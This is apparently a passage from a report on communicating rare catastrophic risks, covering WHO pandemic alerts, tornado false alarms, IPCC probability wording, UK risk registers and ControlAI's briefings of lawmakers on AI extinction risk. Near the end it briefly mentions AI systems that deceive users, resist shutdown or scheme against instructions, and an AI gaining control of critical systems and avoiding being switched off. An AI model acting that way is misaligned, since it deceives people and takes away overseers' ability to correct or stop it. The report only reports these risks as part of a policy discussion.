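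The virus killed an estimated 105,700 to 395,600 people, according to *Fineberg*, an interview from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. That is similar to the toll of a relatively mild flu season, but the victims were younger, so more years of life were lost. Many governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than 6 million people.

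In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German physician in the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, called for an inquiry into a "false pandemic". He suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO. In June 2010 the assembly adopted a report that accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. That month, journalists writing in the *British Medical Journal* revealed that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on flu drugs had taken fees from the manufacturers. WHO was also keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret to shield them from pressure.

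Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that critics also accused WHO of removing severity from its definition of a pandemic just in time for swine flu, which WHO denied. Both sides had some evidence. The formal phases had not depended on severity, but until May 2009 a page on WHO's website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness".

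WHO appointed outside experts, led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the American Institute of Medicine, to investigate. The WHO Review Committee had unrestricted access to internal documents, and its members signed non-disclosure agreements to read confidential legal papers. Its preliminary report cleared WHO of malfeasance (Intellectual Property Watch, *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic*, 2011) and rejected the charge that WHO had overstated the threat (CIDRAP, *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response*, 2011). Although WHO had appointed its members, the committee also criticised the organisation. It called the definition and phases "needlessly complex", criticised the secrecy about the advisers and warned that a severe flu outbreak could kill tens of millions (Cheng, *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*, 2011).

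In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It began to assess severity separately and advised countries to act on their own risk assessments instead of the global phase. WHO still had a formal alarm with no intermediate levels, the "public health emergency of international concern", and declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. Many governments took little action until 11 March, when WHO's director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, although by then the word had no formal effect.

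Member states tried to close this gap in 2024 by amending the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such declarations. The amendments, in force since September 2025 for the countries that accepted them, create a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". To declare one, WHO's director-general must find that a communicable disease meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely across and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
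- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

A fast-spreading but mild virus would probably fail the second condition. The words "at high risk" also allow a declaration before the damage is done, so WHO could again be accused of raising a false alarm.

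### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Officials often worry that people will stop listening after too many false alarms. Tornado warnings are the best test of this, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter published the most worrying result in 2009. They calculated how often recent tornado warnings in each area of the United States had been false, then compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences such as tornado strength. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between areas) higher.

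In a later survey of about 800 residents of tornado-prone areas, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. Yet the residents' own estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. They found no link between a county's actual false-alarm rate and whether people said they would protect themselves. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

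The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which are hard to misreport, but had to infer that people had ignored the warnings. The surveys asked about behaviour directly, but people may claim to be more careful than they are. The warnings also changed. Until 2007 forecasters usually warned whole counties, so many people took shelter from storms that were never near them. Since then, forecasters have warned smaller areas around each storm. Residents also do not use the official definition of a false alarm, so one resident may remember a tornado in the next town as a false alarm while another remembers it as a narrow escape.

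An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests a partial remedy. Participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They followed the advice less when false alarms were very common, but modestly reducing them made little difference. Telling participants the probability of frost helped more.

The studies suggest that false alarms can do harm, but less consistently than officials fear. They may do more harm when a warning is expensive to obey. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert in 2002 and did nothing comparable in later ones. Cities had to pay for most of these measures, and the alerts did not tell them what to look for, so the police had not necessarily stopped believing the warnings.

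### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A warning can also seem false because people acted on it. In the 1990s programmers realised that many computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

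The Y2K bug was a real fault. Engineers had set clocks forward in tests and watched programs fail, and an unrepaired hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It is less clear how much of the spending was necessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared late and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some spending was excessive. But they may have depended less on old software, and they could use repairs that others had paid for.

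Those who repaired computers had a list of the faults they had found, but terrorism warnings are harder to judge because attackers can respond to them. Shapiro and Cohen point out that a successful alert may lead to nothing happening, which leaves the public unable to tell whether it was accurate. After any quiet month, officials can claim this proves the alert worked, and sceptics can claim it proves there was no threat.

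### Faults in the design

France's terrorism plan, Vigipirate, also had coloured levels when Shapiro and Cohen compared it with the American one, but each level required particular measures, such as extra checks at government buildings. French citizens could see what a change of colour meant. Shapiro and Cohen wanted Washington to negotiate such measures with states and companies in advance. Even the Torino scale, which mostly advises the public to do nothing, gives readers more guidance than "orange" did. But attaching actions to a level is not enough if the level measures the wrong thing. Governments had tied their vaccine contracts to pandemic phase 6, which gave them no reason to buy less for a mild virus.

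Alert scales also need a procedure for lowering the level. Frances Townsend, who co-chaired the 2009 review, said members felt that the alert status "doesn't necessarily have a system for going down". An official who lowers the level takes the blame if an attack follows, but risks little by leaving it at orange. The task force wanted whoever wished to keep the level raised to bear the burden of justifying it, and an expiry date does this automatically. The pandemic scale stayed at phase 6 for a different reason. Phase 6 described how far the virus had spread, so WHO had no grounds for lowering it when evidence showed that the illness was mild, and the pandemic officially lasted until August 2010.

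The American directive also combined two quantities in each colour, defining risk as "both the probability of an attack occurring and its potential gravity". The American Psychological Association objected within weeks and suggested separating them, so that yellow might mean a "low probability of a high-severity event". WHO's phases measured only spread, but many people thought they also measured deaths. Separating the quantities does not solve every problem, since critics still found Australia's terrorism levels too general when they rated probability alone.

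Astronomers publish the figures behind each Torino rating, so anyone can look up why an asteroid rates 3. Americans could not look up the reasons for an orange terrorism alert, because the directive called for "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation". People would have the same difficulty with proposed AI alert levels unless those who set the levels published the evidence for each rating.

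## The climate panel's likelihood words: how people read small probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, publishes the evidence behind its ratings. Some of its findings are based on a century of measurements and others on only a few computer models, so its writers have to tell readers how sure they are of each. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them a common vocabulary that separates the probability of an outcome from the quality of the evidence.

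### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC calls probability "likelihood" and has its authors describe it with one of seven terms, which run from "virtually certain" (99% to 100%) down to "very unlikely" (0% to 10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0% to 1%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may base the probability on statistics, computer models or expert judgment.

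Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. To choose one, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and they explain both ratings in the text. Confidence is not a probability, so authors who have low confidence in a finding think that the evidence for it is weak, not that the finding is probably false.

This distinction matters most when a probability rests on judgement. The three centres that tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 nearly agreed, so anyone who distrusted one could check its estimate against another's. But if half of a panel of experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 10% and the other half at 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean (another common way to combine forecasts) is 1%, and nobody on the panel believes either figure. A listener who hears only "1%" or "5%" can't tell how much the experts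 disagree.

Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors should report exactly that, without a confidence level or a likelihood term. Authors may base a likelihood on expert opinion, but giving one without a confidence level implies that confidence is high or very high. They may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Under these rules, the existing estimates of extinction risk from AI would probably get "limited evidence, low agreement" and no likelihood term.

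An official could do little with that rating alone. The same guidance encourages authors to describe improbable but severe outcomes, with numbers where possible, so its advice conflicts when the only numbers are contested opinions.

### How readers translate the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms as the IPCC intends. They paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and move a slider to the probability they thought the IPCC meant. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

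| Term | IPCC's range | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Not tested | Not tested |

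Without numbers in the sentence, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, the same as "unlikely" and more than three times the top of the IPCC's range for that term. Adding numbers lowered this to 17%, which was still too high. It also reduced the share of readings outside the IPCC's ranges, across the four terms, from 53% to 41%. Letting readers look up the definitions helped only slightly.

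Confusing sentences may explain some of the errors. Budescu and colleagues had reworded one of the three "very unlikely" sentences into a double negative: it was very unlikely that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

A much larger study in 24 countries gave similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with the table of definitions or with the range printed beside every term. With the table, only 16% of readings of "very unlikely" and 19% of readings of "very likely" fell within the intended range. With the numbers in the sentence, the shares roughly doubled, to 32% and 37%. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority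 of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the number is worth doing, but even then about two-thirds of readings of these two terms fell outside the intended range.

In every sample, people's readings were too close to 50%. This makes readers less sure than the scientists are of the IPCC's best-known finding, that human activity is warming the planet. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) accused the panel of sowing doubt about its own work. The same error makes a rare catastrophe seem more likely than the speaker meant. The magazine gives the public's mean reading of "very unlikely" as 41%, so a speaker who uses the phrase for a 5% risk may unintentionally exaggerate it eightfold.

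Neither study tested "exceptionally unlikely", the term that would fit the lowest estimates for AI. The term is also too broad to be much use for those estimates. It would cover the superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2030 and by 2100, though the 2100 estimate is 3,800 times the 2030 one.

Budescu recommends printing a range beside every term, and wants the IPCC to redraw its ranges to match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues reanalysed answers from Australia and Britain, ranges derived from Americans' everyday use of the words matched around 40% of people's interpretations, against 26% for the IPCC's ranges. But "very unlikely" would then cover more probabilities, so readers would learn less from it about a rare event.

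### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"

Two phrases can describe the same probability but leave different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 802 people in Britain read an IPCC projection that the world would warm by 3°C and guessed how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with it. The average guess was 42 when the projection was described as "unlikely", 59 when it was given "a small probability" and 62 when it was given a "10–33% probability". "Unlikely" draws attention to reasons something won't happen, and people often use it to contradict a higher estimate, which may be why participants inferred disagreement among the scientists.

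In another experiment, participants looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount to complete a sentence. When the sentence said "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% when it said "there is a small possibility". This resembles the science-fiction problem, because the word "unlikely" can make readers think of an outcome that has no evidence behind it.

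The choice of phrase did not affect how concerned participants were in the 3°C experiment, and it had little or no effect on perceived agreement when a projection went beyond what people already expected. Most people presumably don't expect an AI catastrophe, so the effect may be weak for AI risk too, but a speaker loses nothing by saying "a small chance".

### "1 in 100" or 1%

People compare risks more easily when the numbers share a denominator. In 1999 David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked 633 women which of two pregnancy risks was greater. When the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73% answered correctly. When the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112, only 56% did, perhaps because 384 is the larger number.

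The form can also change how large a single risk seems. Stefania Pighin and colleagues found in 2011 that people judged a 1 in 200 chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome to be greater than a 5 in 1,000 chance, although the two are equal. Later studies found the same effect, but smaller. Percentages avoid both problems until they become tiny, when few readers can tell 0.001% from 0.0001% at a glance.

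For AI, "1 in X" has the further drawback of suggesting that somebody has counted cases. Japan's "about one in a hundred" is based on records of past earthquakes, but nobody has counted 20 cases to arrive at a "1 in 20 chance of extinction". A percentage can give the same false impression, but probably less strongly, so it is the safer choice for a number that comes from opinion.

### The time span

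Suppose that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 99.9%, and the chance of getting through several years is 99.9% multiplied by itself once for each year. If p is the yearly probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Over 80 years, roughly a lifetime, this gives

1 − (1 − 0.001)^80 = 1 − 0.999^80 ≈ 1 − 0.923 = 0.077, or about 8%.

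The yearly and lifetime figures describe the same risk, but people respond to them differently. In the 1970s, Paul Slovic and colleagues told some people that the chance of dying on one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others that the chance of dying over a lifetime of some 40,000 trips was about 1%. In the first group, 10% expected to wear seat belts more, compared with 39% in the second.

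A speaker can therefore make a risk look large or negligible by choosing the period. Giving both figures would be fairer, but only if the formula applies. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent, so a safe year is no evidence about the next. Car trips roughly meet these conditions.

AI may meet neither condition. The yearly risk could rise as systems become more capable, or fall as safeguards improve. The superforecasters evidently did not expect a constant risk. If their 0.38% risk by 2100 were spread evenly from 2022, the risk by 2030 would be about 0.04%, but their median estimate for 2030 was nearly 400 times lower.

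Independence can fail because nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. Suppose that AI carries either a 2% risk every year or no risk at all, and that both are equally probable. The risk in the first year is then 1%, which the formula turns into 55% over 80 years. The correct figure is

0.5 × (1 − 0.98^80) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 40%,

because every safe year makes it more probable that AI is harmless. A speaker with an estimate for one period should therefore quote it for that period and not convert it to another.

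### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Scientists often worry that audiences will mistake an admission of uncertainty for incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only that number, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

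The researchers then combined the first four experiments. They measured effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| How the message expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| As a sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If trust follows a bell curve, a d of −0.55 means about 71% of those who read no caveat trusted the number more than the average person who read the sentence. For the range, the figure is 56%, and 50% would mean no difference. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because the number is less certain than people had supposed. The range hardly affected trust in the source.

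These results also held outside the laboratory and on a divisive subject. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range, and the range had no detectable effect on their trust in the figure or the statisticians. In an experiment on migration figures, supporters and opponents of immigration reacted to uncertainty in the same way.

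Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care for COVID-19. On a seven-point scale, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and had no significant effect on trust in the source. Stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, included a forecast of the coming week's deaths, which is closer to a warning. Adding a wide range, from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day, did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or in the people who made it.

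*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. But an average of zero can hide opposite reactions. In older studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

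### When expert opinion is all there is

In *Paper Summary*, AI Impacts, the research group behind the large survey of AI researchers, concluded from van der Bles's experiments that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." That is a fair reading for official statistics, where somebody has measured or modelled something and can estimate the error, but the range around an AI estimate mostly reflects disagreement among experts. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that reporting such disagreement had a small negative effect (d = −0.12). *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* adds that researchers know little about how people respond to deeper uncertainty that is subjective and hard to quantify.

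The experiments still support some ways of reporting opinion over others. Critics dispute whether opinions like these belong in a public rating, but a speaker who quotes them could say: "In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. Nine-tenths of the answers lay between 0% and 70%. There are no past cases to check them against." This gives the range in numbers and shows that the figure is a judgement. It gives no time period because the survey question had none. Calling the 5% "very unlikely" would imply, in the IPCC's usage, a high confidence that nobody has, and many listeners would think of a much larger number. "Experts are uncertain" would be even worse, because it tells people less and resembles the kind of caveat that reduced trust the most.

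Advice on what to do may also help when experts disagree. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a Canadian study in which participants read that experts disagreed about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water. The participants trusted the government marginally more when it called the micro-organism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

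## Risk registers, exercises and briefings: how officials are told

Most of the experiments on likelihood words tested ordinary readers. Officials and legislators presumably misread "very unlikely" too, but they also have to act on the warning by dividing up a budget, writing an emergency plan or voting. They learn about rare catastrophes from risk registers, exercises that simulate emergencies, and private briefings, none of which needs to alarm the public.

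### The reasonable worst case

The UK government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register, mainly for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The latest edition, published on 14 July 2026, covers 95 risks, from heavy snow to a nuclear "miscalculation" between other countries, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

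Each risk belongs to a government department or agency, whose staff write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. This is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. They estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for malicious acts such as terrorism, because those threats change faster. They also score seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services, and combine the scores into one. Outside experts challenge the results, and each risk gets a place on a grid of likelihood against impact. The table shows the grid's two scales, with examples of impact from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

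| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood scale suits rare events, because it separates a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance and its top score starts at only 25%. The impact scale is much less suitable for catastrophes. Each step up multiplies the number of deaths by about five, but the top score, 5, covers everything above 1,000 deaths. If the scale continued in the same way, Britain's first 200,000 deaths from COVID-19 would score 8, and the death of everyone in the country would score 11. Instead, both score 5, the same as an accident that kills 1,001 people. This may not matter to a planner deciding how many ambulances to buy, but a minister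 who uses the grid to set priorities cannot see from it that one catastrophe would kill tens of thousands of times as many people as another.

### How space weather got on the list

Severe space weather is rare and sounds exotic. Eruptions on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field, cut off electricity and disrupt satellites. The largest storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, happened when the telegraph was almost the only technology it could damage.

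Space weather entered the UK's risk register in 2011 because of a volcanic eruption. In April 2010, ash from Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed much of northern Europe's airspace for several days. According to Hapgood, Angling and colleagues (2021), in *Development of space weather reasonable worst‐case scenarios for the UK national risk*, British reviews found that the disruption would have been much smaller if risk assessors had used existing science. Reviewers then asked what other natural hazards the government had overlooked, and quickly settled on space weather. A group of independent experts formed that autumn to advise officials.

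The experts wrote separate scenarios for power grids, satellites, aviation and other systems, rather than one story about the collapse of modern life. For each, they gave the physical conditions to plan for, typically those expected about once a century, and rated the quality of the evidence. Officials could take the power-grid scenario to the companies that ran the grid and ask what would break. The experts also noted that one storm could cause many of these problems at almost the same time.

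The chance of a once-a-century storm in any five-year period is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%.

The government gives its scenario, a solar storm about as strong as the Carrington event, a score of 4 for likelihood (5% to 25%) and 4 for impact. That puts it in the same box as heavy snow on the 2026 grid, although nobody alive has experienced a solar storm that strong.

Adding severe space weather to the UK's list of national risks helped, but less than campaigners for other hazards might hope. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) credits the Met Office, Britain's weather service, with building a respected forecasting centre, which had a budget of about £6.7 million in 2025–26. The government has also committed about £300 million to a European satellite that should improve forecasts. But fifteen years after the listing, the government had not decided how much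 disruption it would accept and had no agreed messages for the public in an emergency. The department that coordinated the work until 2025 had received few replies when it asked others for their response plans, and had struggled to get senior officials to attend meetings.

Researchers could write similar scenarios for AI, such as one for banks and another for laboratories, and take them to the people who run those systems. Choosing the conditions to plan for would be harder, since nobody can say what a once-a-century AI failure looks like.

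### Where the register puts AI

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Its members included the astronomer Martin Rees, who has long written about threats to human survival. The announcement, UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks* (2021), called the risk system "deficient and too inflexible", centralised and opaque. The committee found weaknesses in the government's planning for improbable, severe dangers and wanted it to prepare for ones it had never experienced.

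The report's main example was COVID-19. When the Lords debated the report in January 2023, the opening speaker recalled that a senior official had called the British assessment a "gold standard" (Parallel Parliament (2023)). A pandemic was already in the top tier of risks, but planners expected influenza, and according to the speaker, they estimated that a coronavirus pandemic would cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died. The planners had included the right kind of disaster but badly misjudged a variation on it, which can easily happen when planners treat one reasonable worst case as a prediction.

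The government said in March 2022 that it agreed with the spirit of the report. It has since extended the period for non-malicious risks from two years to five, begun reassessing risks more often and brought in more outside experts. It has also moved long-term problems, which it calls chronic risks, out of the register. The register now covers only acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response.

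The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, includes AI among 26 chronic risks. It gives none of them a probability, because officials think that ordinary estimates work poorly for slow, interconnected problems. Its AI entry covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses, an international arms race and the possibility that AI might help someone design a biological weapon. It does not mention systems that escape human control. Yet the government had said in a 2023 paper that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, although many experts thought it highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would need to outpace countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

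In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that AI was already covered as a chronic risk, and that the science department's separate AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The guide to the July edition still calls AI a chronic risk. It describes several new entries, including one for failures of digital systems, but none for loss of control.

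This arrangement means officials don't have to choose a likelihood score. On the register's scale, the superforecasters' 0.01% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would score 1, and the AI specialists' 0.35% would score 2. The MIT panel's 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities would score 4, though that panel set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Some experts would call any of these scores absurd. But the government deals with chronic risks mainly through gradual policy changes, and a sudden loss of control would be an emergency. The register's method could also keep such a loss of control off the acute list, because a reasonable worst case excludes anything assessors consider highly unlikely.

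### The American assessment

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess events that could set back civilisation worldwide. The act names asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe changes in climate and threats from emerging technology. Officials must repeat the assessment every ten years. They must also write and rehearse a plan for such events.

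RAND, a research organisation that often works for the American government, produced the first assessment in 2024 and chose AI as the emerging technology. It found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of hazards that depend on human activity. It described AI largely as something that could worsen other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it also considered whether people might lose power to AI systems.

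*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing book by FAS and FLI, two American non-profits, also begins with dangers that policymakers already know. It argues that AI could make large-scale cyberattacks easier and help spread nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Officials are unlikely to dismiss this as science fiction, since governments already employ people to deal with each of those dangers. Governments have no such department for loss of control, and a speaker who presents AI only as something that worsens known dangers may never mention it.

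### Rehearsing a catastrophe

In a tabletop exercise, officials learn about an invented emergency in stages and discuss what they would do. NASA and FEMA have held several about asteroids. In the 2022 scenario, participants had six months before an impact in North Carolina, too little time to build a spacecraft to stop it. The next exercise, in April 2024, included nearly 100 people from American agencies and foreign partners, and its scenario gave them much longer to respond.

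In the exercise, an asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting the Earth in July 2038, about 14 years away. It could be 60 to 800 metres wide, and astronomers would not see it again for seven months because it had moved behind the Sun. The participants could wait for new observations, send a spacecraft past the asteroid or build a more capable one to study it at close range. Many wanted more information quickly but doubted that anyone would pay for a mission before the danger was more certain. One participant knew which option was best but expected Congress to tell them to wait. The participants also could not say who would make the decision, in Washington or internationally, or how a 14-year programme would survive changes of government and yearly budgets.

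The organisers chose a 72% probability of impact, far above the 3.1% that 2024 YR4 reached the following year. A high probability makes a better exercise, because at 3% the participants might have agreed to wait. It also avoids the dispute over the premise that stalls most discussions of AI risk. Participants accept the premise for an afternoon, as they would in a fire drill, and argue about what to do. The drawback is that they may remember the disaster clearly without gaining a better idea of how probable it is.

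AI exercises for officials have mostly dealt with emergencies short of catastrophe. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. By contrast, players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game developed by researchers in Britain, run governments and AI companies as the technology becomes far more powerful. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 games held over four years, in which races between players repeatedly made the game's world less stable. The researchers believed that the game gave players a better sense of how complicated governing AI would be.

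That belief rests on the facilitators' own observations, so it is weak evidence that exercises change anyone's views. In a better test, researchers would ask officials for their estimates and priorities before the game and again some months later, and compare them with officials who had only read a briefing. They would also have to account for the rules, because designers who expect races to be dangerous will probably write rules that make them dangerous in the game.

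The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers material for similar discussions without a game. Its five scenarios range from unexpectedly slow progress to a rapid take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A department can check a policy against all five without deciding which one it expects.

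Even a convincing exercise may achieve little. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the organisers concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Officials had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

### Why preparing wins few votes

Some evidence supports the participants who expected Congress to make them wait. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes in presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

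Voters can have sensible reasons for behaving like this. They see relief payments but not the flood damage that a wall prevented, and they cannot easily tell a useful wall from a wasteful one. Rare hazards make the problem worse. A minister who pays for protection against a once-a-century storm has about a 95% chance of finishing a five-year term without one, and critics can then call the money wasted. If the minister does nothing, a successor will probably take the blame.

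Civil servants have similar reasons to put off preparing for a rare hazard. When the National Audit Office asked why some departments had no plan for space weather, the departments mentioned competing priorities and a lack of resources. For AI, an official would also have to weigh the possible loss of investment and jobs if precautions slowed the industry, and those losses would come well before any benefit.

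### ControlAI's briefings

Campaigners can offer a politician a reward that comes sooner, such as publicity or the approval of worried constituents. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent human extinction from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. It asked each to support a short public statement, which says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The statement also says that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security" and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

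The policy adviser who gave most of the briefings published two accounts of them. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that about one in three of those briefed by mid-May 2025 supported the statement. García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that by February 2026 the adviser had given first briefings to 126 parliamentarians in person and to the staff of 14 others, and that the campaign had more than 100 supporters. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports more than 125 supporters by July. That is about 7% of the roughly 1,700 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures.

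García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the first 70 parliamentarians in these meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from asking a chatbot for help with something like a speech. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to.

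In García Martínez's experience, people responded to the claim "AI poses an extinction risk" by asking "How so?", which left an unknown campaigner to prove it. Showing them the 2023 statement by researchers and company heads, with its list of signatories, worked better. When some listeners objected that the executives were exaggerating to attract investment, García Martínez pointed to signatories such as the scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had risked losing valuable shares by speaking out. Other useful material included opinion polls, newspaper articles and a study in which AI models schemed against their instructions. Comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe, were easy to follow, but the conversation could turn to bridges instead of AI. Listeners also wanted to know what they could do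 about the risk, and one interrupted an explanation halfway through to ask.

Staffers and MPs had warned the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, and this is the campaign's most solid result because the names are public. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to win and that recruitment became easier after 40 or 50, when members began introducing colleagues. The figures are consistent with this. Between the two accounts, the adviser briefed at most 56 more parliamentarians in person, while the number of supporters rose by roughly 75. Some of the new supporters must therefore have signed without such a meeting or long after it.

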